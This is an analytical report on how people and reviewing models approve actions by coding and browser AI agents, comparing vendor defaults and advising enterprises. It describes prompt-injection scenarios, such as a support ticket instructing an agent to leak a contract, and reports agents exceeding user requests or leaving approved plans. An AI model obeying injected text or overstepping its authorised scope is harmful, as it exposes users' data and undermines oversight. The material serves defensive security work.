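Anthropic tested approval prompts and automatic review in a programming study with 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told what it was measuring. Once in each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Automatic review blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

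The reviewing model blocked all but six of the commands that people refused, and it also blocked 800 that people approved. Requiring both a person and the model to approve each command would therefore have stopped 943 commands, instead of the 937 the model blocked alone, but it would have required a prompt for every command.

People also got worse at blocking dangerous commands as a session went on, blocking about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the fatigue argument, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

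The testers had less reason to be careful than most users do, because they worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at stake. Anthropic also benefits if customers let its agent run for hours. Even so, real users could do much better than the 13.6% rate and still do worse than the model.

Yan's participants blocked a far larger share, despite having no software background. They read plain descriptions such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", while the testers read commands. Yan's participants also saw unwanted actions often enough to stay alert. If those differences explain the gap, prompts in a browser could work considerably better than Anthropic's figure suggests, provided they are rare and clearly worded.

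Other coding studies also find weak oversight, though they look more at how people review finished work than at how they respond to permission prompts. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent and were often highly confident even when they had missed defects that caused no visible failure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents and found that, among those whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% became more lenient. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip the agent's explanations because reading them takes too long.

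Anthropic also compared real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

### How often the reviewing model is wrong

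A reviewing model can miss a harmful action or flag a harmless one. All the published error rates in this table come from coding. Most of Anthropic's rates come from its engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents | Not applicable | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, 52 real actions that exceeded the request | 17% | Not measured |
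| Anthropic, 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not measured |
| Apollo Research, artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls it "the honest number" because these were real cases of an agent going too far.

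Anthropic's reviewer runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic's decision to accept more risk for far fewer interruptions is defensible, but some customers might prefer the opposite.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

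Yang and colleagues found much worse rates because their test concentrates on this weakness. The actions looked routine, and were wrong only because of whose files or which system they affected. In all three products, the reviewer blocked permitted and forbidden actions at statistically indistinguishable rates. The requests were deliberately vague, so these aren't everyday error rates, though people do make vague requests. Claude Code's figure is based on only 24 forbidden actions.

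Stronger reviewing models didn't reliably reduce errors, but adding a sentence that stated the limits of the task did. For example, the sentence might allow the agent to delete only files that were in a certain environment, owned by Alex and part of one component. With these sentences, misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex, while false alarms fell to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no forbidden action in 384 runs. The researchers derived the sentences from the answer key, so a real user's instructions would probably leave more gaps.

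### Whether the coding figures apply to browsing

Anthropic says that Claude in Chrome uses the same review mechanism as Claude Code. But a shell command usually shows what it will do, while the effect of a browser click may depend on the page. In Claude Code, the reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, which keeps hostile text away from it. In Chrome, it can also receive a screenshot, so it lacks that protection.

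Mistakes are also easier to undo in coding than in a browser, where an agent can't take back an email it has sent. Claude Code lets the agent edit files within a project without review, partly because version control keeps the earlier copies.

The closest test to browsing comes from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic, some of them through browser tools. Against three Claude models, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with every safeguard off, and none succeeded with automatic review. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without safeguards, the test reveals little about how well automatic review works. It made a bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where the attack success rate fell from 19.03% to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs used its own simple browser connection, without the protections in either company's Chrome extension.

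Anthropic has published injection results for the extension, described earlier, but not a false-alarm rate or a comparison with human approval. If the 0.4% false-alarm rate from coding carried over, about 4% of ten-step tasks would trigger a false alarm, which most people would tolerate. Almost all of them would trigger one at the 37% rate that Yang and colleagues measured on vague requests.

The evidence on fatigue is more likely to apply to browsers than the error rates are, because fatigue appears with phone permissions as well as coding. How much and how quickly people's vigilance falls in a browser is still unknown.

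### One plan, three sites or ten actions

Products that ask for approval can ask about the whole plan, each site or each action. Suppose a parent wants an agent to find a children's swimming course that fits around school, reserve a place and email the dates to a grandparent. The task takes ten steps:

1. On the school's website, the agent opens the home page, finds the calendar and reads the term dates.
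2. On the swimming club's website, it opens the timetable, filters the courses, chooses one and submits a booking form.
3. In webmail, it opens a new message, writes it and sends it.

| | Whole plan | Each site | Each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parent sees | The sites and the approach, before work starts | The name of a site, when the agent wants to use it | The next step, with the page in view |
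| Decisions | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Shows a visit to an unexpected fourth site | Yes, if software enforces the plan | Yes | Yes |
| Shows an extra recipient on the email | No | No | Only if the prompt lists recipients |
| Shows private text added to the booking form | No | No | Only if the prompt includes the text |
| Shows harm built up from ordinary-looking steps | Rarely | No | Rarely |

These counts exclude the extra prompts some products add for sensitive steps. Under plan approval in Claude's classic panel, for instance, the parent would probably get a second prompt before the agent enters the child's date of birth.

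If the parent approves a plan before the agent has read any of the three websites, hostile text on those pages can't influence the decision. People also seem to take plans more seriously than permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts, though many of those who reject a plan may just want a different approach. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a browser study with 48 participants, agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based oversight, but participants were not comparably better at stopping such actions once they were visible.

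A plan also puts the limits of a task in writing, like the sentences that helped the reviewing models. An automatic reviewer could check each action against both the approved plan and the original request. But the plan has to be binding, and in at least one test Claude opened a site outside its plan.

Site approval is good at exposing attempts to send data to an unfamiliar website. Like ChatGPT's allowlist, it doesn't stop an attack that uses only approved sites. For example, a note in the club's timetable could tell the agent to paste the parent's latest emails into the comments box.

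Approving each action gives the parent a chance to catch this, but only if the prompt shows what the agent is about to submit. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in deployed agents show a raw command on one line, with less information than users get for plans or file edits. Even a detailed prompt can leave out what matters, as when the last prompt in the swimming task asks about clicking "Send" but the harm comes from a recipient the agent added two steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* identifies this as a new difficulty with agents, because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action.

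The best number of prompts is probably between one and ten. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checks where they save the most time, based on the minutes spent checking and the work lost when an early mistake goes unnoticed. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The model deals with errors that people can repair. To protect against attacks, the check has to come just before an irreversible step, however long the check takes.

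For the swimming task, three decisions by the parent would cover most of the risk. The parent would first approve the plan, and software would confine the agent to the three sites. The parent would then check the completed booking form and the finished email, including its recipients, before each goes out.

### If neither check is certain

Vardanyan objects that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate any class of them. He considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent with access to someone's bank, email and company systems. Anthropic concedes that automatic review "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For browser tasks that involve money, messages sent in the user's name or important files, it advises users to watch closely or consider manual approval.

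Neither human approval nor automatic review by a model eliminates risk. In the available figures, the model stops 89% of dangerous commands and human approval stops 14%, which is a good reason to prefer the model for routine actions.

Those percentages describe an average user. Someone who reads every prompt may be worse off with automatic review, which Anthropic's engineers call "arguably a regression" for such a person.

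A model's failures are also easier to repeat than a person's. Text that gets past Anthropic's reviewer once may work on every customer who uses the reviewer, until Anthropic finds out. People's lapses are more scattered, although attackers can exploit those too. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire users out with requests or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

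*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, finds that commercial agents often offer automatic review as the only alternative to constant prompts and give users few ways to adjust it. Claude Code does let customers add rules for actions that its reviewer should never approve, even at a user's request, but the reviewer still has to recognise those actions.

Above all, the reply doesn't address Vardanyan's main argument, which compares detection with limits in code rather than with human approval. If code blocks a payroll site, the site stays blocked even when the reviewing model and the user would both have approved access.

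## The defaults side by side, and what one company inherits

Whether code blocks an agent from a payroll site by default depends on the product and on who manages the browser. The table gives each product's defaults for the five settings. The "Managed" column shows the defaults for an organisation whose administrator has changed nothing. Dates are those of the documentation or report supporting an entry. "Probably" marks an inference, and "not documented" means the vendor doesn't state a default.

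### The comparison table

| Setting | Product | Consumer | Managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it on? | Claude in Chrome | Once the user installs the extension (Nov 2026) | On for Team, and for Enterprise unless already disabled; off for HIPAA customers (Nov 2026) |
| | ChatGPT Chrome extension | Off until the user adds the plugin and extension (June 2026) | Not documented for this plugin (Nov 2026) |
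| | Gemini auto browse | Not documented; probably on for US and Indian subscribers (Dec 2026) | Off until a policy enables it (Apr 2026) |
| | Edge, Browse with Copilot | Off until the user selects it and accepts a notice (Aug 2026) | Off until an administrator lists sites (Edge 148 onwards, 2026) |
| | Comet | On, as part of the browser (June 2026) | Not documented; probably on (undated) |
| | Brave AI browsing | Off, behind a flag (May 2026) | Not documented |
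| | Firefox Smart Window | Off until the user opens it and signs in (Oct 2026) | Not documented |
| Which sites and tabs? | Claude in Chrome | All but adult and piracy sites; current tab and its tab group (Nov 2026) | Same, until an owner writes an allowlist (Aug 2026) |
| | ChatGPT Chrome extension | Any host the user approves (June 2026) | Not documented; probably the same (Nov 2026) |
| | Gemini auto browse | Sites Chrome judges relevant, plus shared tabs (July 2026) | Effect of empty site lists not documented (May 2026) |
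| | Edge, Browse with Copilot | Trusted list, others after a prompt; current window (Aug 2026) | Listed sites only (Edge 148 onwards, 2026); Copilot Cowork, once on, any site (Nov 2026) |
| | Comet | Every site; no tab limit documented (Nov 2025) | Probably every domain without a rule (undated) |
| | Brave AI browsing | Any encrypted site not flagged as dangerous (late 2026) | Not documented |
| | Firefox Smart Window | Current page, added tabs, history on request (Sept 2026) | Not documented |
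| Which accounts? | Claude in Chrome | Chrome's logins and, in the Cowork panel, existing connectors (Nov 2026) | Same (Nov 2026) |
| | ChatGPT Chrome extension | Chrome's logins; no apps until the user connects them (late 2026) | Apps on for Business; new ones mostly off for Enterprise and Edu (late 2026) |
| | Gemini auto browse | Chrome's logins; private Google apps after permission (Mar 2026) | Workspace apps on, probably in Chrome too (2025) |
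| | Edge, Browse with Copilot | Edge's logins (Aug 2026) | Microsoft 365 content the employee can open (late 2026) |
| | Comet | Comet's logins; Gmail once connected (2025) | Probably the same (undated) |
| | Brave AI browsing | None (late 2026) | Not documented |
| | Firefox Smart Window | Logged-in pages the user has open (Sept 2026) | Not documented |
| When does it ask? | Claude in Chrome | Automatic review in the Cowork panel; classic panel not documented (Nov 2026) | Same, but Enterprise gets the Cowork panel only after an owner enables it (Nov 2026) |
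| | ChatGPT Chrome extension | At each new host and before sensitive actions (June 2026) | Not documented (Nov 2026) |
| | Gemini auto browse | At the start, at sensitive sites, usually before purchases and messages (July 2026) | Not documented |
| | Edge, Browse with Copilot | At sites off the trusted list (Oct 2025; probably unchanged) | At sign-in and before final saving or submitting (late 2026) |
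| | Comet | Once per task, and before logins and purchases (Nov 2025) | Same; "Always Allow" probably on offer (undated) |
| | Brave AI browsing | When a second model flags an action (late 2026) | Not documented |
| | Firefox Smart Window | Not documented for form filling (Oct 2026) | Not documented |
| What can it never do? | Claude in Chrome | Create accounts, trade, modify system files; pages conflict on purchases (Nov 2026) | Same (Nov 2026) |
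| | ChatGPT Chrome extension | No fixed list documented (June 2026) | No fixed list documented (Nov 2026) |
| | Gemini auto browse | No fixed list documented (July 2026) | No fixed list documented |
| | Edge, Browse with Copilot | Use saved passwords or cards (Aug 2026) | Leave the site list (Edge 148 onwards, 2026) |
| | Comet | Open local files (Feb 2026) | Same (Feb 2026) |
| | Brave AI browsing | Open settings or the extension store (late 2026) | Not documented |
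| | Firefox Smart Window | Buy, sign in, change browser settings (Sept 2026) | Not documented |

Most of the gaps are in the managed column, although administrators need these answers more than anyone. An administrator with a test account can fill many of them in a few minutes. Apart from Claude under the HIPAA configuration, only Browse with Copilot in Edge for Business blocks every site by default.

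A default can also change without any action by the company. In late August 2026, Anthropic described the browser built into its desktop app as off by default on Enterprise plans. By late November, it was on unless the organisation had turned it off.

### Twelve work sites and one hostile page

This example uses invented numbers to show the combined effect these defaults can have. A company's 200 employees use twelve websites for work, including webmail, payroll, a customer database, a support desk, a file store and a calendar, and stay signed in to all of them. The company has installed an agent with no site restrictions. Besides the work sites, the agent can open one page that contains a hidden injection. For simplicity, each site counts as a single origin.

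Let R be the set of origins the agent can read and W the set it can write to. A transfer takes data from an origin in R to a different origin in W. There are |R| × |W| ways to choose one of each, and |R ∩ W| of those choose the same origin twice. The number of possible transfers is therefore:

|R| × |W| − |R ∩ W|

With everything open, both sets contain 13 origins, which gives 13 × 13 − 13 = 156 transfers. The table compares this with narrower arrangements and counts a connected mailbox as one more origin.

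| Arrangement | Readable | Writable | Transfers | To the hostile page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 13 | 13 | 156 | 12 |
| Four allowlisted sites | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| The same four, plus a mailbox the agent can only search | 5 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| The same four, plus a mailbox it can also send from | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0, but email can go to anyone |
| Two readable sites, one of them writable | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

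Of the 156 transfers, 132 run between two work sites. Twelve carry company data out to the hostile page. The other twelve carry data from that page into a work site, so the agent could copy a false bank account number into payroll, for example.

The allowlist removes both groups of twelve, but it doesn't keep hostile text out. Suppose the four sites are the customer database, the support desk, the file store and the calendar. Customers write the support tickets and read the replies, so an attacker can submit a ticket telling the agent to paste a contract from the file store into its reply. Three of the twelve transfers that the allowlist still permits end at the support desk.

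In the last arrangement, the agent can read the support desk and the customer database but can write only to the database. A malicious ticket could corrupt a customer's record but couldn't extract one. If the company made the support desk the writable site instead, the count would still be 1, but the transfer would send customer records to whoever wrote the ticket. The count therefore indicates how many paths someone has to think about, but it is a poor measure of how much harm each could do.

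It also leaves out leaks within a site, such as from one email to another.

### What saved approvals and connectors add

Suppose a new employee chooses "always allow" each time a product asks about a new site. After n approvals, the agent can make n × (n − 1) transfers without a site prompt, which is 2 after two approvals, 12 after four, 56 after eight and 132 after all twelve. The twelfth approval adds 22 transfers, though it looks the same to the employee as the first.

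Some approvals also cover more than the employee intended. Google Sheets and Google Forms share the host docs.google.com, so someone who always allows that host for a spreadsheet has also let the agent type into an attacker's form. The formula doesn't capture this leak either, because the spreadsheet and the form have the same origin.

The mailbox rows in the table show a different problem. Connecting a mailbox for searching adds only four transfers to the allowlisted company's twelve. Letting the agent send email too adds four more and undoes the allowlist's main benefit, because the agent can again reach a stranger. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, recommends reviewing capabilities in combination because access to sensitive data and the ability to send it outside together create a disclosure path.

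### How often an attack might succeed

Suppose each of the company's 200 employees gives the agent ten tasks a week, or 2,000 in all. If one task in 1,000 exposes the agent to a prompt injection, that makes two encounters a week, or 104 a year. If 1% of those succeed, the company should expect 1.04 successful attacks a year. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 65%.

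The estimate is proportional to each guessed rate, so if either is wrong by a factor of ten, the company could see one success in ten years or ten a year. Some evidence supports the success rate. In Anthropic's harder test, the rate was 3.8% for Opus 5 without extra safeguards, which would mean about four successes a year here, and 0.3% for Fable 5 with them, or about one every three years. These comparisons are rough because test attacks differ from those a company meets by chance.

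The encounter rate is little better than a guess, because Chen and colleagues' collection of flagged pages shows that there are many possible injections but doesn't measure how often an agent encounters one.

Successes are also unlikely to be independent, because one malicious ticket may work on every employee whose agent reads it. An average of one success a year could mean several in one morning and then none for years.

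If most hostile text is on the open web, an allowlist reduces how often the agent encounters it. An allowlist does little to stop someone who targets this company through its support desk, but it still limits the damage a successful attack can do. OpenAI's guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential thing an agent can do before someone or something else has to make another decision. For the unrestricted company, that might be sending the payroll file to a stranger. With four sites allowed, it might be disclosing a contract in a support reply, and with two, corrupting a customer record. Most companies could tolerate one corrupted record a year, but few could tolerate leaking the payroll file that often.

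### Gartner's advice to block

Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies, recommended in December 2025 that they block AI browsers for now. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, the firm's analysts objected that default settings "prioritize user experience over security". They worried about injection, and about an agent booking the wrong flights, entering credentials on a phishing site, or completing an employee's security training. They thought organisations with a low tolerance for risk might need to keep the block for longer.

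Gartner still left companies a way to approve an AI browser. Briefly's *Block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future* quotes Gartner's suggestion that companies assess the AI service behind the browser, and train users even if that service passes.

A year later, the recommendation is harder to apply. Gartner defined an AI browser as one with an AI sidebar and the ability to act on websites for the user. According to Thurrott's *Gartner*, Edge already met that definition in 2025. Chrome now does too, and extensions from Anthropic and OpenAI can add an agent to a browser the company has approved. A company that blocks only Comet's installer therefore blocks very little. To follow Gartner's advice, it would also have to turn off the agents in Chrome and Edge by policy, block the extensions, and disable the browsers inside the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps.

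### What the security agencies advise

Government agencies have favoured narrow use of agents over a ban. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published joint guidance on AI agents in general. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether a simpler solution, such as dropping a low-value process, would do. In the illustrative company, this advice would rule out using agents for payroll and probably for webmail.

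The agencies warn about stale "allow" decisions, where a system checks permission once and an attacker exploits that permission later. A saved site approval has the same weakness. The agencies also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve something.

It's debatable whether Claude's automatic review meets that last condition, because Anthropic chose the rules but a model applies them. The agencies recommend using a second agent to check tasks against policy. They also say a person should approve a high-impact action first, so automatic review fits their advice best as an extra check on routine work.

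Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed with interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted without authorisation. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC wrote mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents, but much of the advice applies to browsers. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC recommends denying network access by default where possible and permitting only the connections a task requires. The advice ranks network restrictions on a four-level scale, with unrestricted access at the bottom. An agent that can open any website would presumably rank at or near the bottom.

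The NCSC counts OAuth grants and authenticated sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the harm it could do if it failed or an attacker took it over. It also wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from any person's. Agents that use an employee's logged-in session don't meet that standard, because the website identifies them as the employee. As a result, according to the joint guidance, an attacker's actions look legitimate in the logs that investigators review.

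In its guide, OpenAI similarly advises companies not to treat an agent's identity as equivalent to an employee's, and to prefer short-lived credentials limited to one task. But its Chrome extension works through the user's existing logins, so a company that installs it unchanged will not yet have the setup OpenAI thinks enterprise agents should be moving toward.

### Whether a ban drives use out of sight

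The usual objection to blocking is that employees will use agents anyway, where the company can't see them. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that such bans "are rarely sustainable long-term strategies". OpenAI also warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed alternatives.

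Surveys support part of this. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 UK and US employees by the security company BlackFog. TechIntelPro reports that 63% thought it acceptable to use AI tools without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option, and that 51% had connected unapproved tools to other work systems. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 52% of employees admitted using AI tools without approval, while 90% of executives were confident that they could see which tools their organisation used.

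The surveys are decent evidence that unapproved use is common, but weak evidence that banning agentic browsers makes things worse. They covered AI tools in general, most of which need only a web page and some pasted text, and they didn't compare companies with and without bans. BlackFog and Okta also sell products that address the problem they measured.

An agentic browser is easier to keep away from company systems than a chatbot is, because it does its most useful and most dangerous work in logged-in accounts. An employee can run an agent on a personal laptop, but the agent can reach payroll only if the payroll system accepts logins from that laptop. A company that limits work logins to managed devices can largely enforce a ban on agents in those accounts. Without that limit, the objection that employees will switch to personal laptops is much stronger.

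The 63% figure comes from employees judging a situation with no approved tool, so a company that blocks most agents has good reason to offer an approved agent limited to a short list of sites. The illustrative company, for example, could give its support team an agent that reads two sites and writes to one. A hospital or a bank may reasonably decide that even this is too much for now.

### An order for checking the settings

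A security team rarely has time to check everything at once, so it makes sense to start with limits that are enforced by code and that each prevent many transfers. Settings that rely on someone's attention can be checked later.

1. List every agent that employees could run, including extensions, browsers inside desktop apps and personal profiles on work computers. Give each an owner, and turn off any that nobody will own. Checking only one browser isn't enough. If a user's preferred browser is unavailable and the request didn't name one, Anthropic says that Claude tells the user and continues in the other. A task could therefore move from a built-in browser with no logins to Chrome with all of them.
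2. Set a site list that excludes everything else, then ask the agent to open a site that isn't on it. This need not inconvenience employees. In Claude's built-in browser, Anthropic lets a blocked page load if the employee types the address, but disables Claude's tools there.
3. Look through the remaining sites for places where outsiders can write or read, such as tickets, shared documents and forms. Make those sites read-only for the agent if the product allows it. Otherwise, consider removing them.
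4. Review connectors separately, because site lists may not cover them. Turn off sending where the agent only needs to search, and revoke unused grants at the service that holds the data.
5. Clear what has already built up. This includes saved approvals, old logins and imported cookies. Turning off cookie import in Claude's built-in browser leaves earlier imports in place until they expire or the user clears them.
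6. Decide which actions need a person's approval. The six agencies suggest sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Payments, outgoing messages and changes to permissions belong on most companies' lists. Automatic review can handle the rest.
7. Plant a harmless injection on a test page or in a test ticket and see what the agent does. Then practise stopping it. Ending the task may leave a token valid, and revoking the token may not stop work already under way, so the team needs to practise both. The NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are watching.
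8. Repeat the checks on a fixed date and whenever a vendor adds a capability. In Claude, a role with access to "All capabilities" silently gains each new one, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*.

A small firm with only an afternoon should at least list its agents, set the site list and review the connectors. If its product can't restrict agents to listed sites, a separate browser profile signed in to only two or three accounts is a reasonable substitute.
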